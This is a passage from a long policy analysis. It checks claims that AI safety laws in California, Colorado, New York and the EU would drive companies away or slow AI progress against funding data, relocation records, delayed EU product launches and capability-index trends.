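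Wiener called the warning about departures a "tired argument". According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he argued that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company that left would still have to comply. This point is central to the dispute because whether a law gives a company a reason to move depends on what makes the law apply to it.

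| What triggers the duty or tax | Example | What a company or person gains by moving |
|---|---|---|
| Where a company produces | Limits on smoke from a factory | Escapes the duty and can go on selling to the same customers |
| Where its users are | SB 1047, SB 53 | Nothing, unless it also stops serving the state |
| Where a person lives | A state income or wealth tax | Escapes the tax |

Economists call the first case the pollution-haven hypothesis, which says that strict environmental rules push dirty industries towards places with lax ones. A cement works that moves to another state can pollute more and still sell in the state it left, whereas an AI developer that moves has the same duties as before and must also pay for the move. Even strong evidence that factories move to avoid pollution rules would therefore be a weak guide to what AI developers will do.

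Wiener's reply doesn't settle whether firms would leave, though. The GDPR also applies to companies based elsewhere if they serve people in Europe, yet investment in European start-ups still fell relative to investment in American ones. A likely reason is that a young company in Berlin finds most of its first customers in Europe, so the law covers nearly all its business, while one in Boston can wait years before selling there. California's frontier developers, by contrast, sell to the whole country from the start, as their rivals in other states do. But a founder might also avoid California because of what she thinks its legislature will do next, and moving would at least get her away from its other laws.

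The reply also doesn't cover companies that stop serving the state. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in annual sales, a tenth of them in California. Few companies would give up $500 million in sales to avoid, say, $20 million in compliance costs. But under SB 1047, a developer might have had no choice but to withhold a model if it couldn't show that the model's risks were reasonable, so Lofgren's worry about unreleased models deserved more attention than the worry about companies moving.

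Wiener also overreached when he told reporters that the bill was "not going to in any way impede innovation". That claim was as sweeping as anything Encina wrote, and no numbers supported it either.

The verdict on all of these forecasts is **condition not met**, because Newsom vetoed the bill that was supposed to drive the companies away. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office objected that the companies faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

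### SB 53 as a weaker test

SB 53 is too mild to test what Encina and OpenAI predicted, but it can test the broader belief that developers leave the first state to impose safety duties on them. California has been in that position throughout 2026, because the laws in New York and Illinois don't start until January 2027. A developer that thought it could escape such rules by moving has had a full year to do so.

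Encina reported that AI start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6% of the world total. Its data came from Crunchbase, a company that tracks investments. TechBriefly (2026) summarises a later Crunchbase report with the same measures for 2025.

| Bay Area AI start-ups | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $27.4 billion | $126 billion |
| Share of world AI funding | 52.6% | 60% |
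| Share of the number of deals | 16.6% | 22% |

These numbers rule out the claim that the long argument over SB 1047 scared investors away from the Bay Area. They provide almost no evidence about the effect of SB 53, because Newsom signed it only at the end of September 2025. The 2025 column is better read as a baseline for California's first year under a frontier AI rule.

Most of the evidence for 2026 concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. Techmeme's *Global VC funding hit a record $510B in H1 2026* cites Crunchbase's count that the two companies raised $217 billion between January and June. That was 43% of all venture capital invested worldwide, and 1.7 times what every AI start-up in the Bay Area raised in all of 2025. These are the developers with the heaviest duties under SB 53. Whatever the law costs them, it didn't stop investors from funding them in California.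 In August, OpenAI asked for a stronger version of the law, which suggests it isn't planning to leave the state to avoid it.

Anyone who predicted that a substantial part of the industry, measured in dollars, would leave California within a year of SB 53 would have been wrong. Smaller losses are much harder to rule out.

**A few large companies largely determine a region's share of AI funding.** TechBriefly reports that 77% of AI funding in 2025 went into rounds of $100 million or more, which only 233 companies received, leaving about $48 billion for all other AI companies worldwide. If the Bay Area's smaller start-ups got 22% of that, in line with the region's share of deals, they raised about $10.6 billion. If one in ten of them had left, the Bay Area's share of world AI funding would have dropped from 60% to 59.5%, a change too small to notice. By contrast, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports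 that Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026, close to a third of the world's venture funding. If Anthropic had moved to Nevada that spring, the figures would have shown a huge loss for California even if every other company had stayed.

Counting deals gets around this problem to some extent, since a $2 million round counts as much as a $20 billion one. The Bay Area's share of deals rose between 2023 and 2025. Its share of American seed rounds, usually a start-up's first major funding, also rose by five percentage points to about 33% in 2025, according to a summary of Crunchbase data on CryptoRank. New companies can most easily choose another state, so this is useful evidence against a gradual drift away, but the data end just as SB 53 took effect. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) also notes that American AI has become more spread out across the country when measured by number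 of start-ups rather than dollars.

**The sources measure different things.** Dowd (2026), in *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025*, puts the Bay Area's total start-up funding for 2025 at $39.92 billion. Walker (2026), in *Bay Area Startups Raised 154 Billion in 2025 Alone*, puts it at $154 billion, nearly four times as much. Both work for Carta, which makes software for managing company shares, but Dowd counted only start-ups that use Carta, while Walker used data from another firm, Dealroom. Crunchbase's figures imply a total close to Walker's, about $156 billion, because they put AI funding at $126 billion, or 81% of the Bay Area's start-up capital. Comparing Walker's figure for one year with Dowd's for the next would make the region's funding appear to fall by about three quarters.

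Even Crunchbase's figures aren't quite consistent over time. Encina's figures imply that AI start-ups worldwide raised about $52 billion in 2023, but the later report gives $65 billion. If the Bay Area's $27.4 billion is still right, its share that year was nearer 42% than 52.6%, and it has risen more since then than the table shows. A more striking inconsistency in Encina's deck is that it credits Bay Area companies with 59% of American AI job postings in late 2023, but the whole of California with only 15.31% that year. The sources for those two figures can't have been counting the same kind of job.

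The boom in AI funding would hide a modest effect of regulation on investment in California. HumanX's *AI Investment Doubles to $211B as Bay Area Cements Role* (2026) reports that AI companies worldwide raised $114 billion in 2024 and $211 billion in 2025. California's share of the world total is a better measure than the dollar amount because a boom raises funding everywhere. But the boom may also have raised the Bay Area's share, because it has favoured developers of very large models, who were already in San Francisco. That share might have reached 63% even if nobody had proposed a frontier law. Each percentage point of the 2025 total is worth $2.1 billion, enough to give 420 start-ups $5 million each.

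Funding is also a poor measure of where people work. Crunchbase and similar firms credit an investment to the city of the company's headquarters, but a developer can raise $10 billion in San Francisco and spend most of it on a data centre in Texas. OpenAI's prediction was about engineers, so headcounts or office leases would test it more directly. The job category in Encina's deck is too broad to be much help. If a defence contractor shut a Californian laboratory with 3,000 researchers, employment in the category would fall by 2.7% even if no AI company had left.

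Some departures in 2026 may be unrelated to safety rules. Fox Business' *AI giant Palantir moves its headquarters to Florida* lists Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the billionaires leaving California for Florida over a proposed wealth tax. People can escape a tax on residents by moving. Anyone who blames SB 53 for founders leaving California this year will have to separate the law's effect from the tax's, and the tax looks like the more likely cause for a billionaire.

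California's cluster of AI companies probably discourages them from leaving. Gil (2026), in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, calculates that companies within an hour of San Francisco held 91% of the world's private AI market value at the end of 2025. Gil is an investor, and a few very large valuations account for much of that share. But engineers and employers attract each other, so a company that leaves alone gives up a lot. Encina argued that other American states had clusters that could attract Californian firms. They do, though on Gil's figures none is close in market value. If companies did start to leave California, each departure could make the next one easier. Nothing in the funding data suggests that this has started.

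### Palantir's move to Florida

Critics of Colorado's SB 24-205 can point to a real departure. On 17 February 2026 Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies, announced that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. It was Colorado's most valuable listed company, worth more than $300 billion. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Governor Jared Polis learned of the move only when the company announced it.

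Palantir gave no reason in its one-sentence announcement on X, and CBS News' *Palantir, controversial data company tied to ICE, CIA, multiple countries' militaries* says the company didn't answer a request for comment.

Some commentators found a reason for Palantir's move in its annual report. Rutledge (2026), in *Colorado Regulatory Climate Draws Scrutiny After Palantir Relocates Headquarters to Florida*, wrote that the company "made no bones about what prompted the move" and quoted a passage about Colorado's AI law. Palantir did warn investors in that passage that complying with such laws could be "difficult, onerous, and costly", and it compared Colorado's law with the EU's AI Act.

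But the passage is a warning about risks and doesn't mention the move. American companies have to tell investors about anything that might seriously hurt the business, and most interpret this broadly. The risk factors in Palantir's *Form 10-K* take up about 50 pages and include bugs in its software, patent lawsuits and the terms of open-source licences, so the Colorado law's inclusion doesn't show that it prompted the move. Palantir had also raised the law in its report for the previous year, according to Colorado Politics' *Palantir exit could deal $178M blow to Colorado economy* (2026), and then stayed in Denver for another twelve months.

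Moving Palantir's headquarters would have been an ineffective way to avoid SB 24-205. xAI is based outside Colorado and still sued over the law. A Denver employer using Palantir's software to sort job applications would have had duties under the law wherever Palantir was based. The law also wasn't in force yet.

None of this excludes the law as a cause. Executives can leave because they dislike the direction a state is taking, and they may act before a law starts. That would be a genuine cost of regulation, and one that a comparison of companies before and after the start date would miss. In Palantir's case, though, there are many other candidates:

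- Protesters had targeted its Denver office over its work for the immigration authorities and the Israeli military.
- Two of Colorado's Democratic members of Congress had just promised to give the company's donations away to immigrant-rights groups.
- Colorado was debating a graduated income tax with higher rates for high earners, while Florida has no personal income tax.
- Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, had already moved to Miami, and so had other wealthy investors and at least one large financial firm.

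Palantir had also left a state before, moving from Palo Alto to Denver in 2020, when neither California nor Colorado had an AI safety law. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, gave a reason that concerned political culture, saying the company didn't share Silicon Valley's values. Palantir stated no reason for the other move.

It's unclear how much Colorado has lost. Polis put Palantir's workforce in the state at about 500 or 600. The new headquarters was at first a co-working space in a suburb north of Miami, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026). The phone number on Palantir's annual report still had a Denver area code, and the company hadn't said whether any staff would move.

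The Common Sense Institute, which had earlier forecast 40,000 lost jobs from the Colorado law, estimated that the state's economic output would drop by $178 million if Palantir relocated 90 workers. That is almost $2 million per worker. Palantir takes in only about $1 million in revenue per employee worldwide, so Colorado suppliers, shops and restaurants would have to lose about another $1 million per worker, which is a lot. The institute also assumed the figure of 90 for a move that Palantir hadn't announced. Kelly Caufield, the institute's director, said that mounting regulation was "a part of Palantir's decision", but she gave no evidence from the company.

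The Palantir example is even weaker evidence for the argument about frontier AI rules, because the company mainly connects its customers' data to language models that other companies have trained.

### How often companies leave Colorado

It is hard to interpret one company's departure without knowing how often companies leave anyway. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *New Report Tracks Colorado Company Relocations, Lost Opportunities to Other States* (2026) describes 98 cases between 2019 and 2025 in which Colorado lost out to another state. The chamber's foundation found them through news reports, company filings and layoff notices. The cases with job figures involved just over 13,600 jobs in total.

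This is about 1,900 jobs a year over seven years, in a state with roughly three million jobs. The true number must be higher, because companies often leave quietly and many of the 98 cases had no job figures. But the count also includes projects that Colorado hoped to win and never had. It leaves out companies that moved in, so it can't show whether the state lost jobs overall.

The trend gives the critics some support. The foundation found 27 cases in 2025, up from an average of about 12 a year over the previous six years. The chamber blames a regulatory climate it calls "increasingly burdensome". That could be right, but the chamber is a business lobby campaigning for lighter rules, and researchers who rely on press coverage usually find more recent cases than old ones. Colorado passed its AI law in 2024, but it also changed many other laws in those years, and the chamber's total doesn't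 separate AI companies from other businesses.

Texas attracted 21 of the companies, and California came second with 10. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to choose California, so at least some of these moves must have had other causes, such as customers, investors or skilled staff. California is so large that it would attract some companies whatever its laws were. Relative to population, Texas drew more than two and a half times as many as California, as one would expect if taxes, land prices and regulation mattered somewhat. The figures are consistent with regulation being one influence on where companies go, but seldom the deciding one.

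### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to send the state an incident report under it. A company that left New York in 2026 could only have been responding to what it expected from the law. Developers began registering in November, but registration shows only which developers expect the law to cover them, not what compliance costs.

Even in 2027 it will be hard to test the prediction by whether companies leave New York, because the companies with the heaviest duties mostly aren't based there. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. New York had 5.29% of the country's AI job postings in 2023, compared with 15.31% for California in the same count, and many of New York's were probably at banks and media companies that use AI but have no duties as frontier developers.

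A count of departing headquarters would therefore come out near zero whether the law was harmless or very expensive. It would be more useful to record which models developers offer in New Jersey but withhold from New Yorkers, and whether the large developers keep hiring in their New York offices at the same rate as in, say, Seattle. Anyone making that comparison would need to collect the 2026 figures before January as a baseline.

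## Threats to leave Europe, and products released late there

Most of the largest AI developers are American, so they have few jobs in Europe to move elsewhere. But they can stop selling in the European Union or release products there later. They have released many products late there. The best-known threat to stop selling there altogether lasted two days.

### Altman's remark

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to reporters at University College London about the draft AI Act. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, according to *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023). He worried that the draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk", which would have brought extra safety requirements, and said there were technical limits to what OpenAI could do.

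European politicians took Altman's comments as a threat. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said legislators would not be "blackmailed by American companies". On 26 May Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

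Altman said OpenAI would leave only if it couldn't comply, and the text he was worried about changed. His condition was not met, so his remark shouldn't count as a failed prediction. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that the final Act classes a system as high-risk because of what people use it for, such as credit scoring, and judges general-purpose models separately by their capabilities. ChatGPT is therefore not high-risk merely because a bank could use it to assess borrowers. OpenAI instead has duties under the chapter on general-purpose models, and it has said it can work with them.

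It is unclear whether the remark helped to change the draft, but Altman was at least bargaining. He said he had heard that the draft would "get pulled back" and suggested a different definition of general-purpose AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023). If warnings like his do soften laws, a company's decision to stay can't show that the original text would have been harmless.

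OpenAI has since expanded in Europe. In September 2023 it advertised nine jobs at its first EU office, in Dublin, including one for a privacy program manager, according to IAPP's *OpenAI to open EU office* (2023). It later announced offices in Paris, Brussels and Munich. A company that expected to leave probably wouldn't open new offices, but they are poor evidence that complying with regulation costs little. Some of the jobs exist because of regulation, and an Irish base lets a company deal mainly with Ireland's privacy regulator instead of the regulators in all 27 member states.

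### Why delay is more likely than departure

A company that leaves a market gives up all its sales there, while one that delays a product loses only what that product would have added. Suppose a developer earns €3 billion a year in the EU and has a new model that would raise this by 5%. Leaving would cost it €3 billion a year in sales. Holding the model back for two months would cost about €25 million, and some customers would buy later. So a rule can delay new models in Europe even when forecasts that it will make companies leave are badly wrong.

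The table lists some of the best-known AI products that reached the EU late or not at all.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Nearly 4 months | Privacy (GDPR) |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | Privacy (GDPR) |
| Claude 3 Opus, web version | March 2024 | May 2024 | 71 days | None identified |
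| Meta's multimodal Llama models | September 2024 | Withheld from EU developers | No end date | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | End of March 2025 | 5 months | Competition (Digital Markets Act) |
| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | About 3 months | Competition (Digital Markets Act) |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Announced June 2026 | No date as of June 2026 | Unknown | Competition (Digital Markets Act) |

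Companies or regulators blamed privacy law for three of the seven delays and competition law for another three. Nobody blamed the AI Act for any of them, and the first three launches came before it entered into force.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees many American technology companies' compliance with EU privacy law, held up Google's Bard because the company had not yet given it enough information. Meta paused the European launch of Meta AI after the commission asked it to stop training on Facebook and Instagram posts. The commission also took the social network X to court for using public posts to train its Grok model. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, argued that users don't expect companies to use their posts this way, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. On her view, the wait protects something Europeans have a right to.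 Anyone weighing up the delay should count the privacy it protected as well as the time lost.

Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, from the EU. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* points out that Meta still planned to release them in Britain, which has similar data protection laws. The licences for the 2024 and 2025 versions barred individuals and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal models, but let Europeans use finished products that contained them. So a Munich start-up couldn't lawfully build on the models, but an American competitor could do so and sell the result in Munich. This is the clearest harm to European innovators among the seven cases.

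Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals. In a statement covered by Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*, Apple said regulators' reading of the law would force it to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' private data. Apple also said the Commission had rejected all its proposed solutions. The company held back Siri AI in Europe only on the iPhone and iPad, and it was still due to reach users there on the Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro headset. The AI Act can't explain that difference, because it covers assistants on Macs and iPhones alike. The Digital Markets Act can, because its duties apply to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's.

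Companies have reasons to exaggerate how much the law delays their products. Blaming EU rules makes a developer look better than admitting its product wasn't ready, and it puts pressure on legislators. Bill Echikson, a policy researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), thought uncertainty about fines caused the delays but that companies might also be "making a political point about overregulation".

### A count of 375 releases

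*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives a better idea of how common delays are than a list of famous cases can. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for Britain was 7%.

GovAI then used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each of 68 cases. (The 68 seem to include both regions, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26.) It tentatively attributed 56 of them, or 82%, mainly to regulation. In nine, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or lack of language support. If the 82% holds for the EU alone, regulation delayed or blocked about 34 releases there, or one in eleven of the 375.

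Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for models that handle images, audio or video. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. The British figures support this, because Britain has no AI Act and had well over half as many late or missing models as the EU. GovAI thinks the EU's higher count probably comes from its stricter enforcement and its slower guidance on how privacy law applies to language models.

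The practical effect was smaller than 11% suggests, at least for access to the best model. GovAI compared release dates with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by capability. The EU had to wait for the top-ranked model only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, but European programmers could use the model through Anthropic's developer interface on the same day as Americans.

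Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the models the four companies released to the public came late to the EU or Britain. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models already applied in those months, so this is evidence against the claim that those duties hold products back. The evidence is weaker because the Commission could not enforce the duties at the time.

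The GovAI study has several problems as a measure of the burden of regulation. It has not been formally peer reviewed, and the public statements it relies on come partly from companies that want lighter rules. It also weights all releases equally, so a minor research model counts as much as a new version of ChatGPT. Meta had the highest rate of late or missing releases in the EU, at about 26%, and the overall figure would be lower without it. Most importantly, the study compares Europe with America, so it would record no delay if a developer spent three extra weeks on European paperwork and then released its model everywhere on the same day.

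John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said policymakers should treat delayed access as a factor when they design AI rules (quoted in Markeviciute 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The same article says companies also commonly cite the AI Act as a reason for late launches, but GovAI's count gives little support to that explanation for the models it covers.

Some recent delays have no obvious connection to European law. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports one. Anthropic had limited its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners because criminals might misuse it. GovAI reports that American export controls later led the company to pull both Mythos and the widely available Fable, and suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.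 Such cases shouldn't be attributed to the AI Act without evidence that the Act caused them.

### Start-ups that said they might go

European start-ups can't do without the EU market as easily as an American company can, but they can move. The most useful early evidence on whether they would is the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI. It covered 113 start-ups and other AI developers in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden in October and November of that year. According to its summary, 16% were considering either giving up AI development or relocating outside the EU.

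The body of the survey gives the figure as about 12%. Respondents could tick more than one answer, and the 113 companies seem to have given 142 answers. Eighteen answers would be 16% of the companies and about 13% of the answers, so both percentages probably describe the same small group. The group could include fewer than 18 companies, because one company could tick both "shutdown" and "relocation". appliedAI didn't publish separate numbers for the two.

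The questionnaire offered the statement "We relocate our AI activities to outside the EU", while the summary says companies "consider" it. A founder who was only thinking about moving had no better option to tick. Before this question, respondents had also rated the difficulty of seven requirements and eight further obligations for high-risk systems, which would make most people feel more negative about the law. About 16% of respondents expected the Act to have a positive effect on their business, at least as many as chose leaving or stopping.

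The sample is small and not random. appliedAI distributed the questionnaire with national AI associations, and founders who were worried about the law had more reason to answer. Europe had as many as 1,600 AI start-ups at the time, by some estimates, and appliedAI acknowledged reaching only some of them. Only 65% of respondents had familiarised themselves with the Act before taking the survey.

Even so, between a third and a half of the survey's respondents thought their main product would be high-risk, while the Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. Respondents may have misread the draft, and companies with high-risk products were probably more likely to respond, but the gap is wide enough that the Commission's assumption looks optimistic for start-ups.

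Companies could say they would move without having to do it, and in 2022 saying so was also a way to influence a law still under negotiation. Moving means finding new offices, persuading staff to come and possibly losing customers. A company that moves but keeps selling in the EU must still comply with the AI Act. The law also changed after the survey, so the companies were reacting to a version that never took effect.

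A few did more than threaten to leave. One investor told appliedAI that it had "flipped" a high-risk European start-up to the United States because of the regulatory risk. A flip usually makes a new American company the owner of the European one. The engineers can stay in Europe, but future profits go abroad, and the next investors are often abroad too. Another investor advised founders to set up an American parent company to hold their intellectual property. If companies usually leave this way, counting closed European offices would miss most departures.

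A healthcare start-up interviewed for the survey was developing software to warn hospitals when pressure in a patient's brain was likely to rise, but was thinking of switching to AI for music and other creative arts. Certification under the EU's medical device rules would already cost it €300,000 to €400,000 and take around a year. Before the AI Act existed, privacy rules had led the company to abandon another model, which predicted how much donated blood a hospital would need. The hospitals' data protection officers had no means of giving it the necessary data. The AI Act might add only modestly to such a company's costs and still be the reason it gives up.

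European start-ups were moving to America long before the AI Act, so any later count of departures needs to be compared with the earlier rate. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that, of 147 "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021, 40 (27%) had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. None of those moves can be a response to an AI law in force. Investment is an obvious attraction. According to appliedAI's own report, American start-ups received 53% of the world's investment in AI start-ups in 2021, while those in the EU received 6%.

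Simply counting the AI companies that have left Europe since 2024 would therefore mostly measure the pull of American investors and customers. Asking founders why they moved would help, because they have less reason to bluff after they have left.

### The Code of Practice

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. In July the Commission had published a voluntary Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter matters only to developers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code can follow it to prove they comply with the Act, while others have to prove compliance some other way.

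About 26 companies had signed the code of practice by the day before the duties began, according to Kroet (2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists the signatories.

| Developer | Response to the code |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed all three chapters |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused |

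The list had 28 full signatories in the spring of 2026 and 21 by September. Eight had dropped off and one had joined. None of the eight was a major developer, and the European Commission doesn't explain why they dropped off.

Kroet (2025) reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Meta's chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". He also complained that the code went further than the Act. That would be a reasonable ground for refusing a voluntary code, but the Act still applies to Meta.

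xAI's choice is more surprising. Opponents of AI safety rules usually object to the safety duties, yet xAI accepted the safety chapter and turned down the ones on transparency and copyright. For this company at least, the safety requirements seem to have been the easier part to accept. It's hard to generalise from one developer, but it is a useful warning against treating everything in the AI Act as "safety regulation" when adding up its costs.

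The signatures show that most leading developers chose to comply rather than leave, but they are only weak evidence that complying is cheap. The Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code, and signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The American government accused the Commission of forcing companies to sign. A company can also think the law is a mistake and still sign because the code is the easiest way to obey it. Mistral, the leading French developer, signed although it had recently joined other European firms in asking for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

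The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with $200 billion in turnover, 3% is $6 billion, or 6,000 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of California's SB 53. A developer that wanted to avoid the EU's rules would have far more reason to withhold a model from Europe than from California.

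No major developer appears to have withdrawn a model from the EU because of the AI Act, either when the duties began or in the first weeks of enforcement. This is evidence against predictions of a rapid withdrawal. It is weaker evidence about the long run, partly because the rules became enforceable for new models in 2026 but will not be for existing ones until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission could also be much stricter, or more lenient, than developers expect. GovAI's researchers warned that enforcement might still create barriers, according to Figueiredo (2026).

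### The postponed high-risk duties

Most of the warnings about European start-ups concerned the Act's duties for high-risk systems. These were due to start in August 2026 for software used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed the two start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

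No company has yet had to comply with the Act's high-risk duties, so the condition behind the start-ups' warnings has still not been met. If few of appliedAI's respondents have moved, supporters of the Act can't take that as proof that the duties are harmless, and critics can't attribute any departures so far to the cost of complying.

Critics could still blame firms' expectation that the duties would come. The investor who moved a start-up to America in 2022 was reacting to a draft, and the healthcare company was thinking of changing its business four years before the first deadline. A postponement doesn't bring back a company that has already left, and it prolongs the uncertainty for those that stayed. It may also have wasted money that careful firms had spent preparing for 2026.

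The delay gives researchers time to prepare a better test than they would have had in 2026. They could record now where Europe's high-risk AI start-ups are registered, where their engineers work and who owns them, and collect the same facts for similar start-ups whose products aren't high-risk. If the first group starts leaving faster than the second as December 2027 approaches, the Act would be a plausible cause.

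## Whether AI development slowed after rules took effect

Opponents of frontier AI rules also predict that the rules will slow AI development, wherever the developers are based. OpenAI told Senator Wiener in 2024 that SB 1047 would slow innovation, and David Sacks wrote in 2026 that fifty state regimes threatened to stifle it, but neither said by how much. A testable version of the claim would be that the best available models improve more slowly once a rule applies than they would have without it. Two sets of rules have applied long enough to look for such a slowdown. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

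Capability scores are the most direct measure of whether AI development slowed, and release dates are a useful second measure. Research spending is a poor guide because a safety requirement can raise it while slowing the research. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models themselves use. A law requiring such monitoring would increase research spending but reduce the amount of research it funded.

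A different problem with investment totals is that a few huge deals dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) puts such deals at about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. It also found that IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% in the EU's 27 members alone. A change in the dollar total after a law takes effect may mostly reflect which companies happened to raise money that year, and so may the Bay Area's rising share of AI funding.

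### Capability scores before and after

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since then the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, in nearly a straight line.

The table compares how fast the record rose before and after each law's rules began to apply. GPT-5 came out five days after the EU duties began, and GPT-5.2 Pro came out three weeks before SB 53 took effect, so the table uses those releases as the dividing points.

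| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the EU duties | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 | GPT-5, August 2025: 150.0 | 14.8 |
| After the EU duties | GPT-5, August 2025: 150.0 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 162.5 | 14.9 |
| Before SB 53 | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025: 155.1 | 14.8 |
| After SB 53 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025: 155.1 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 162.5 | 15.0 |

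The pace barely changed at either date, but the result depends on where the comparison ends. Fable 5 still held the record on 1 September 2026, when Epoch's data end. If the comparison runs to that day instead of 9 June, the rate since SB 53 drops to about 10 points a year, and a critic could claim that the law cut progress by almost a third.

The record had stood for 84 days by 1 September, but this does not show a slowdown, because the record rises in steps. o1-mini held it for 96 days and o1 for 104, both before either set of rules applied. Claude Opus 5 also came within a point of the record in July.

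A supporter of regulation could mislead just as easily by comparing progress since August 2025 with progress from an early starting date. Models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison would make it look as if the pace of progress more than doubled once the EU regulated AI. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, more than a year before the EU duties began, and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used other measures as well, including a mathematics index and the length of tasks models can complete, and some of those also sped up with reasoning models.

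The number of releases didn't fall either. Epoch's data include 32 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI released between January and August 2026, the same number as in those months of 2025. Anthropic's count rose from four to seven, and Google's fell from ten to seven. Four models set a new overall record in each period. The data cover only models that Epoch has scores for, and they count a small, cheap model the same as a flagship, so the exact match is partly luck. Still, a law that made developers hold back many models should have caused a visible drop.

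### How large a slowdown the trend could hide

A straight line through the five records set before the EU duties began rises by 14.4 points a year. Extended to 9 June 2026, it predicts a record of 162.6, almost exactly what Fable 5 scored. But a forecast from five points is imprecise. Its 90% range runs from about 155 to 170, so the close match is not strong evidence that the rules changed nothing.

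That range gives a rough idea of which slowdowns the data can exclude. The record rose by 12.5 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5. If the rules had taken away a share *s* of the progress in those ten months, then:

record without the rules = 150 + 12.5 ÷ (1 − *s*)

If the rules had halved progress, the record without them would have been 175, well outside the forecast's range. If they had cut progress by a third, it would have been about 169, just inside the range. If they had cut it by a tenth, the record would have been about 164, which nobody could reliably distinguish from 162.5 because Epoch's margin of error on Fable 5's score is about three points either way. The index is therefore evidence against predictions that the rules would cripple AI development, but a 10% loss of progress, which would matter a great deal over a decade, could easily go unnoticed.

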